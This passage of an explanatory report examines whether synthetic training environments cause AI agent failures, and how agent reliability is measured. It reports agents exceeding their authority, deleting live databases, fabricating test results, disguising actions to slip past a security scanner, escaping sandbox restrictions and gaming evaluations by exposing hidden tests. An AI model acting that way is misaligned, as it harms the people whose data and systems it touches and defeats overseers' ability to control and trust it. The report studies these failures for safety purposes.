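Three measures reduced the effect: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The third, called inoculation prompting, cut the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated in over 99 per cent of attempts. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to see itself as one that breaks rules.

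Whether permission to cheat prevents other misconduct seems to depend on how the model receives that permission. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then let it learn to cheat on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not stop the cheating from spreading to other misconduct.

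MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the training and observed the result, so their experiment is much better evidence of cause than an audit. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misconduct, so additional training alone can't explain that misconduct. But they had told the model about the cheats and selected vulnerable environments, so the experiment does not measure how much harm accidental faults do in a normal training run. Attempts to reproduce the spread from cheating to other misconduct in openly released models have given weaker and less consistent results. In some attempts, the models habitually cheated on coding tasks but showed almost no other misconduct. The effect may therefore depend on the model, or on how it learned to cheat.

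Anthropic later trained a more recent model on 80 production environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found weaknesses. In simulated scenarios, the resulting model attacked other organisations' systems and interfered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the released models behaved as badly. In a simplified simulation of one attack from 2026, which Anthropic reported separately, the model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight production models never did.

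This is good evidence that faulty environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but we can learn little from it about how much they produce in practice. All 80 environments were exploitable, whereas Anthropic had flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix, even counting faults of every kind. The attack also took place in a simulation, where another language model made up the replies to the agent's actions.

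### The search for a cause after the 2026 incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic identified two recurring problems. The models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic searched the models' training for the source of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause.

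The search did find a suggestive pattern in the training of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. In about 0.025 per cent of training attempts, it did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified this by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These attempts were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because the environment was faulty. The claim was true in training, where the websites and applications were fake, but the model used the same justification during the incident, while connected to the real internet.

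Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. If so, repairing verifiers and removing impossible tasks would not be enough, because a model could still learn from sound synthetic environments that its actions have no real consequences.

Mild forms of biased reasoning became rarer during Mythos 5's training, however, falling from 3.4 per cent of early attempts to 2.0 per cent of late ones. The excuse that the surroundings were fake also became rarer. If training had rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become more common. Anthropic concludes that its environments do not directly encourage it. A few tasks could still have rewarded it while the average fell, and it's unclear whether the mild forms in training are closely related to the severe form in the incident.

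Anthropic has stronger evidence about a set of environments that it built but left out of training for the released Mythos 5. In these environments, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 in a few of them but released a version that had not trained in any, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and partly because employees found the released version more usable. Anthropic now considers this decision a mistake.

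Anthropic later took a checkpoint from midway through the model's reinforcement learning and continued training it on a wider set of these environments. A language model rated biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better, and the average fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released model, trained from the same checkpoint, averaged 4.1. The shared starting point makes this a better comparison than one between different generations of model, but Anthropic describes only one run of each kind. The released model had also trained with a new penalty for unnecessary questions, which may explain part of the difference.

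In a simulated test based on the incidents, the older Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic hypothesises that better training environments caused the improvement, but the comparison can't confirm this because the models differ in many other ways. The newer models took these actions only when they believed, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

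Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution. When the company compared the two versions of Mythos 5, the audits showed only a small difference, within the usual variation between training runs. Better audits might have detected the problem, but they would still have been simulations, and a model may notice that it is in one.

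A configuration error was also a cause of the incidents, and a more immediate one than anything in training. It left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was not. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of the models' behaviour, and says its imperfect control of environments "may have contributed". All the evidence about its training comes from the company itself, though it has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently with access to transcripts and employees.

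## What failures have been recorded after deployment?

AI agents have deleted live databases, misreported their own work and evaded restrictions, but nobody has publicly traced any of these failures to synthetic training. In the most informative case, OpenAI suspended its staff's access to a long-running model in 2026 after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. Several better-known incidents, including the break-ins at Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, happened during evaluations rather than after deployment. Nobody yet knows how often agents fail in ordinary use, because most incident counts leave out successful tasks.

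### When a failure is evidence about synthetic training

Suppose the support agent repeats a refund request after a timeout and pays the customer twice. If the simulated payment service never timed out in training, the training is a plausible cause. But the shop may have instructed the agent to retry every failed call, and a well-designed payment service would have rejected the duplicate. A model with no simulated training might have made the same mistake.

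A failure therefore counts as evidence about synthetic training only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent's training is known in enough detail to establish which environments it used and what they left out.
2. The failure follows from a difference between training and use. Here, the double payment would have to follow a timeout of a kind that the agent had never met.
3. A comparison excludes other causes. The best one would give the same task, instructions and permissions to a copy of the agent that had trained with timeouts.

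A failure that doesn't meet these conditions may still be serious and may show that the agent had too much access, but it can't show that a different kind of training would have prevented it.

It also matters whether a failure happened in deployment or in an evaluation. A deployed agent works for customers or the developer's own employees, while an agent under evaluation does a task the developer set to find out what it can do, sometimes with safeguards removed. An evaluation connected to the internet can harm outsiders, but its failure rate would not apply to ordinary work.

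### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical claim about distances between points. During limited, monitored internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's deployment tests had not detected, so the company paused access.

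One of its two main examples involves the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, and published its work. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this did not erase the mistake as a reset would have in a synthetic environment. Other contestants had already seen the submission, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

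In the other example, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to obtain them. When an automated scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions so that the scanner would not recognise them. It was open with the user about this, explaining in its comments that it was avoiding the scanner. OpenAI concludes that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even if each step looks acceptable.

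These examples are weaker evidence about deployment than they appear, because OpenAI says the first happened during an internal evaluation, and in the second the model was looking for solutions in an evaluation system. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of sessions or failures, so outsiders can't calculate how often the model misbehaved.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new adversarial evaluations from the failures it had observed. It also trained the model further because it had found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long attempts. A new monitor checks the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user reviews it. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily.

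OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The low rating seems generous for the second case, because the damage was avoided only when the command happened to time out. A replay doesn't reproduce the original situation exactly, so the model may behave differently by chance. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

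Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praises OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the report, but argues that OpenAI contained the problem without solving it. He thinks the model's goals still override its instructions, and he doubts that forgetting its restrictions was why it escaped them. He is right that the replay measured how many bad actions the safeguards caught, not whether the model attempted fewer. OpenAI claims that improving on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, which would partly answer his objection, but it gives no figures.

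The case doesn't meet the first condition for attribution, because OpenAI reveals little about how it trained the model. The clear difference between short tests and long use explains why OpenAI missed the behaviour, but not why the model had learned it. Mowshowitz suggests that training the model to persist also taught it to persist when restrictions blocked it. This is plausible, since getting past an obstacle in a synthetic environment often earns a reward and rarely a penalty. But a model could learn the same habit from tasks on real systems.

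The comparison with earlier models is also inconclusive, because they may have given up either because they were less persistent or because they couldn't find a way through. OpenAI's extra training in remembering instructions is closer to an experiment, since the company changed the training and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. But it is hard to tell how much this training helped without results from a version that lacked it.

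### Failures in customer use

The best-known case from customer use occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. During a freeze meant to prevent any changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, a Japanese article on agent failures, Lemkin had told the agent 11 times not to change anything, and it had reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

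According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also fabricated test results, created fake data and incorrectly claimed that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and the software blogger Jack Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried it and recovered his data. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

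Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents it as his claim. Little is public about the agent's training, and the damage has a simpler explanation. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the working database of a company called PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* mentions that the agent, which ran on Claude, met an obstacle and decided to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly describes Cursor, the coding tool involved, as operated by Anthropic, when it belongs to a separate company. The distinction matters because the company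 that trained the model, the company that wrote the instructions and tools around it, or the customer who decided what it could access could each have caused the failure.

A case from July 2026 is more consistent with a training effect. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Backups restored only some of the data. In synthetic training, every database is disposable, and Anthropic has suggested that its models may assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. But human programmers also confuse test and production systems, and this developer had given the agent unrestricted rights. To tell whether training contributed, someone would have to repeat the task with the same misleading settings and a model trained less in simulation.

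A similar explanation may apply to an outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro. An Amazon engineer was using Kiro to fix a small bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. According to @IT, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the best solution, and the tool was down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions. Deleting everything and starting again is often sensible in a disposable container. But Kiro also had a human operator's permissions, without which it could not have caused the outage.

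Agents have also deleted personal files. In July 2025, according to Vanlightly, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. In December 2025, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy up the packages in an old project, and it ran a command that erased the user's entire home directory. In autumn 2026, the University of Chicago law professor William Baude asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. The agent told him what it had done, and he recovered the files from Dropbox. Tom's Hardware could not establish which Claude model he was using.

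Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how a Swedish television programme lost a finished season in October 2026. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both accounts could be partly right, since a person must have given the agent its access, and the backup system also failed.

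### Incidents in evaluations and training

An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI's statement that this happened "during an internal evaluation". The agent had to find information about public spending on medicine. When the portal refused some of its requests, it got around the restrictions and viewed internal file names and unpublished statistics. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that it wrote files to an internal server. The portal held no individual medical records, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

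OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August while reviewing its own records, and notified the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The government had not noticed the intrusion, so without OpenAI's review the case might never have become public.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also began in an evaluation. OpenAI states that it was testing several models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Their assignment included finding weaknesses, so the failure was that they attacked systems outside the test. A customer service agent would rarely be in a comparable position.

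Anthropic's four incidents also happened during security tests. The company searched the models' training and found no single root cause. In a similar case, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a configuration error gave one of Google's Gemini models access to the internet in May 2026, and the model entered the systems of three real companies.

Failures can also occur in training. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities on 17 October 2026. The software replaced the long record of the model's work with a summary, a routine step that saves space. The summary was accurate, but the model began to look for a program for vehicle expenses that nobody had mentioned. It then wrote scripts that would have secretly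 copied outgoing email to an unauthorised address. It never ran the scripts, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring found them.

OpenAI had full access to this model's training but was still uncertain what caused the behaviour. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes the company's suspicion that it "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections", which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. If the developer can't identify the cause of a failure in its own training run, outsiders are unlikely to find it from a news report about a customer's database.

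The public record is also incomplete. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes the first six reports under those rules, which followed within two weeks. California's attorney general has since alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The alleged figure does not separate incidents in customer use from those in tests.

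### What kinds of failure are these?

These cases include four kinds of failure, and one incident can involve several. An agent takes a wrong action when it makes a harmful mistake during work it had permission to do, as Claude did when it deleted Baude's notes. It falsely reports success when it claims to have achieved something it hasn't, as Replit's agent did with its fabricated test results. It exceeds its authority when it does something that its user or the owner of a system has not allowed. It fails to stop when it carries on after an obstacle or instruction that should have ended the attempt.

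The table shows how well each case meets the three conditions for attribution. "In outline" means the developer has described some of the training, but not enough to reconstruct it. "Plausible" means a difference between training and use could explain the failure.

| Setting | Case | Kind of failure | Training known? | Caused by a difference from training? | Other causes excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
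| Customer use | Replit, 2025 | Exceeded authority; false report | No | Not shown | No |
| | PocketOS, April 2026 | Exceeded authority | In outline | Not shown | No |
| | Production database taken for a test one, July 2026 | Wrong action | In outline | Plausible | No |
| | Personal files deleted by Gemini CLI and Claude Code, 2025 | Wrong action | No | Not shown | No |
| | Baude's lecture notes, 2026 | Wrong action | No, model unknown | Not shown | No |
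| | Swedish television series, 2026 | Disputed | No | Not shown | No |
| Developer's own use | Amazon's Kiro | Wrong action | No | Plausible | No |
| | OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Exceeded authority; failure to stop | No | Plausible | Partly |
| Evaluation | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Exceeded authority; failure to stop | No | Not shown | No |
| | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Exceeded authority | No | Not shown | No |
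| | Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Exceeded authority; failure to stop | In outline | Plausible | Partly |
| | Gemini, May 2026 | Exceeded authority | No | Not shown | No |
| Training | Email scripts, October 2026 | Exceeded authority (scripts never run) | In outline | No, it happened in training | No |

No case meets all three conditions. Anthropic's case comes closest, because the company compared two versions of a model, only one of which had trained on tasks that rewarded accepting failure. But it measured the difference in tests, not in the incidents.

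Of the four kinds of failure, failure to stop has the clearest link to synthetic training in controlled experiments. Agents trained only on solvable tasks in an artificial map service rarely reported that a task had become impossible. Similar training might explain why an agent treats a refusal from a government portal as an obstacle to get around, but the Medicare agent's training is unknown, and a model might also learn to persist from text written by people.

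False reports are probably more common than the table suggests, because a user may never check an invented test result but would likely notice a missing database. The problem may also be getting worse in some models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This result comes from OpenAI's evaluations, so it doesn't show how often customers encounter the problem.

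### What ordinary use looks like

Most deployed agents have much less freedom than those in the incidents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results come from 86 systems that were in production or pilot use. Of these, 68 per cent took ten or fewer steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five.

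Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 68 per cent figure would be roughly 56 to 79 per cent. But they came largely through events and professional networks linked to the researchers. The interviewed teams had also all reached a pilot or full deployment, so companies that had abandoned an agent because it kept failing would mostly be missing. The limits may have loosened since 2025, as models have become able to work alone for longer.

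The teams kept their agents reliable mainly by restricting what the agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with predefined steps. Some agents could only read data, while others could change a live system only after their changes passed checks in a sandbox. In one team, the agent recommended actions and engineers carried them out. If an agent stops for review after ten steps, errors have little chance to accumulate, and a person may catch a mistake before it does damage. Reliability was still the developers' main concern. Thirty-eight per cent named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority.

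Few of these teams could have traced a failure to training. Fourteen of the 20 did no fine-tuning of their own, five used supervised fine-tuning in at least some cases, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Seventeen relied on closed models, whose developers need not disclose how they trained them. Teams also found that replacing a model with a newer one could break a working agent, because the agent's instructions and tests depended on how the old model behaved. A failure after such an upgrade would be another example of a difference between development and use, but one unrelated to a simulator.

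### Counts of incidents and their missing denominators

To estimate how often agents fail, we would need the number of failures and the number of tasks attempted. Incident databases provide only the number of failures, and not reliably, because they depend on what people report. Well-publicised incidents also attract several reports each. The AI Incident Database links five reports to the Replit case.

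Cyera, a security company that sells products to protect companies from agent failures, made one of the larger counts of them. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* reports that Cyera's researchers examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. They recorded real damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* puts the number of cases without an attacker at 188. These figures show that agents can cause damage without outside interference, but not whether an agent is more dangerous than an employee with the same access or whether the risk per task has risen.

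Surveys of companies have a different weakness. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Salt Security, another security vendor, found that nearly half of the security and technology professionals it surveyed had "confirmed or suspected" an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. That figure includes suspicions that may not have been real incidents, and a company that runs a million tasks is more likely to have had an incident than one that runs a hundred.

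Developers have better data because they can monitor every session. OpenAI uses one of its models to review complete records of internal coding sessions, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. AI News reports that the system assigns each session a category and a severity level within 30 minutes. Such records could provide both the number of failures and the number of sessions in which they occurred.

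Anthropic has published figures of this kind for Claude Code, though they mostly concern safeguards. In an experiment described by @IT, the company replaced one of the agent's approval requests with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). People also became less attentive in long sessions, catching about 17 per cent of the commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

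This result casts doubt on mandatory human approval of irreversible actions, a popular remedy that Cyera estimates would have prevented most of its 344 cases. That estimate holds only if people read what they approve. In ordinary use of Claude Code, users approve 97 per cent of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but the habit of approving them may make people miss the rare dangerous one. Asking only about irreversible actions would produce fewer requests and might work better, although the experiment did not test this.

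Anthropic also compared real sessions. The figure for harmful production-level actions that the user had not requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, was 6.3 per cent with manual approval and 2.4 per cent with the classifier. @IT does not specify what these are percentages of, so they can't be read as failure rates per task. Users could also choose between the two modes for much of 2026, and those who chose the classifier may have given the agent different work.

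### Has anyone followed a simulator-trained agent into production?

No public study appears to have compared an agent trained only in synthetic environments with a control group in production. Such a study would need two copies of the same model, only one of which had the synthetic training. Both would need the same instructions and permissions, and each would handle a random share of the same customers' requests. Nubank's live trial had a comparison group, but it compared two language models rather than two ways of training the same model.

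The number of tasks needed to compare failure rates may help to explain the gap. If synthetic training doubled the rate of serious failures from one to two in every 1,000 tasks, researchers would need about 23,500 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would also have to check the outcomes independently, because an agent's own report may be false. University laboratories usually don't handle enough requests for this, although large banks and retailers do.

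Outsiders may soon have access to some of the missing information about training. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards. ITPro reports that these organisations can receive training and evaluation data, model versions saved during training, and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. An assessor could then check what a failed agent had encountered in training, and could in principle test an earlier version of the model on the same task.

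## How is reliability over long tasks measured, and what has been found?

Repeated tests measure reliability better than incident reports because they count attempts as well as failures. They show that agents are less reliable than their headline scores suggest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. Nobody has good figures for rare, serious failures, because measuring them takes thousands of runs. Most of these tests are also artificial. When Anthropic had an agent run a real shop, customers persuaded it to make mistakes that no one had thought to simulate.

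### Succeeding every time

Suppose the support agent has an 80 per cent chance of handling the cracked-kettle refund correctly. If eight customers make the same request and the attempts are independent, the chance that it handles all eight correctly is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which is this chance of k successes in k attempts, averaged across tasks. Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same 80 per cent agent, pass@8 is over 99.999 per cent. Pass@k is useful when a test can pick out the one program that works, but not for a task like issuing refunds, where every attempt takes effect.

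To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and average this fraction over all tasks:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all sets of k recorded attempts that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47 per cent. Cubing the 80 per cent success rate would give 51 per cent. That method gives too high an estimate on average, because cubing raises the estimate after a lucky set of runs more than it lowers it after an unlucky one. The estimate from the fraction becomes very noisy when k is close to n. The same ten runs give a pass^8 estimate of 2 per cent, although an agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent has a pass^8 of 17 per cent.

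An agent's success rate varies from task to task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites GPT-4o's results on τ-bench's retail tasks, where it succeeded in 61 per cent of single attempts and completed 25 per cent of tasks in all eight attempts. If its success rate were 61 per cent on every task, the second figure would be 2 per cent. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an agent built on GPT-4o scored 22.2 per cent on one attempt and 8.9 per cent on all three, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if every task had the same success rate. The observed figures are higher because both agents could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

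Newer models show the same pattern. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs across all of METR's data were all successes or all failures. The expected figure would be about 60 per cent if the runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

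An average of 80 per cent is therefore compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 17 to 80 per cent. An agent at the high end is much easier to manage, because it always fails at the same fifth of requests, and a developer can find out which they are and send them to a person. If an agent fails at random, the developer has to check everything.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from Princeton University, treats this kind of consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety. A robust support agent would still issue the right refund if the customer worded the request differently or the lookup tool timed out. Developers of a predictable agent could identify beforehand which requests it would fail on, and a safe agent would do little damage when it failed. The Princeton researchers argue that greater capability does not automatically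 bring greater reliability, so developers have to measure the two separately. One of their test beds is τ-bench, which uses simulated customers.

### Failures too rare to see

An agent that handles nearly every refund correctly might still occasionally send £3,400 instead of £34. If it does so with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without such a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs with no failures, testers can rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only values of p that make this chance less than 5 per cent. For 300 runs, that means they can rule out only failure rates above just under 1 per cent. A shop could therefore see 300 correct refunds in testing and still have about ten serious failures a day if it handles 1,000 refund requests daily.

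Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Repeating the same few tasks helps less than it seems to. Suppose the 300 runs were 30 different requests, each tried ten times. If the agent always gives the same result on the same request, the test contains only 30 independent observations, and the limit is 9.5 per cent. The high share of unanimous results in METR's data suggests this is a serious problem in practice.

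The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. To set an upper limit on the real failure rate after 300 perfect runs in a simulator, a developer would have to add the largest possible effect of the mismatch between simulator and reality. Over a long task, that effect can be far greater than 1 per cent.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR arrives at it in four steps:

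1. It pays experienced professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, this was impossible or gave unreliable results, so METR uses an expert's value.
2. An agent attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results: log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.
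4. It finds the value of t at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, where log₂ t = α/β.

The same curve gives the 80 per cent horizon. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the 80 per cent horizon is shorter than the 50 per cent horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). This factor is 2.6 if β is 1 and 5 if β is 0.6. The two horizons are therefore far apart when success declines gradually with task length, as it does for agents that fail at some short tasks and succeed at some very long ones.

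METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI increases steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They refitted the data for 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the objection applies more to the earlier part of the trend than to its latest points.

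### The latest horizons, and the trouble with cheating

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

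When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

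| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Success | Over 270 | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

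METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense for measuring how often the agent will do the work it was given, but it may underestimate what the agent can do, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work that nobody wanted. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

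### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for METR's curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon. It acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and the agent could not recover from a failure at any of them.

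If T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, the horizon for any other success rate p is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth of it. The formula was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, whose 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes was 0.25 times its 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's curves fitted the results for six models about as well as METR's did, with one fewer parameter.

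People did better on long tasks than the formula implies. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20 per cent of those that took 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4 per cent of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25 per cent, but this must be a slip, because by his own rule doubling the length squares the success rate.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

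Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit the formula either. Its 50 per cent horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, which by the formula implies an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes.

By then, Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model of survival times. Its extra parameter, k, is below 1 if the risk of failure falls over time, equal to 1 if the risk stays constant, and above 1 if it rises. Every model had a k significantly below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this as evidence against his hypothesis and put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies each assumption to Claude Opus 4.5's 289-minute horizon.

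| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Falling risk, k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Logistic curve through METR's two figures | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

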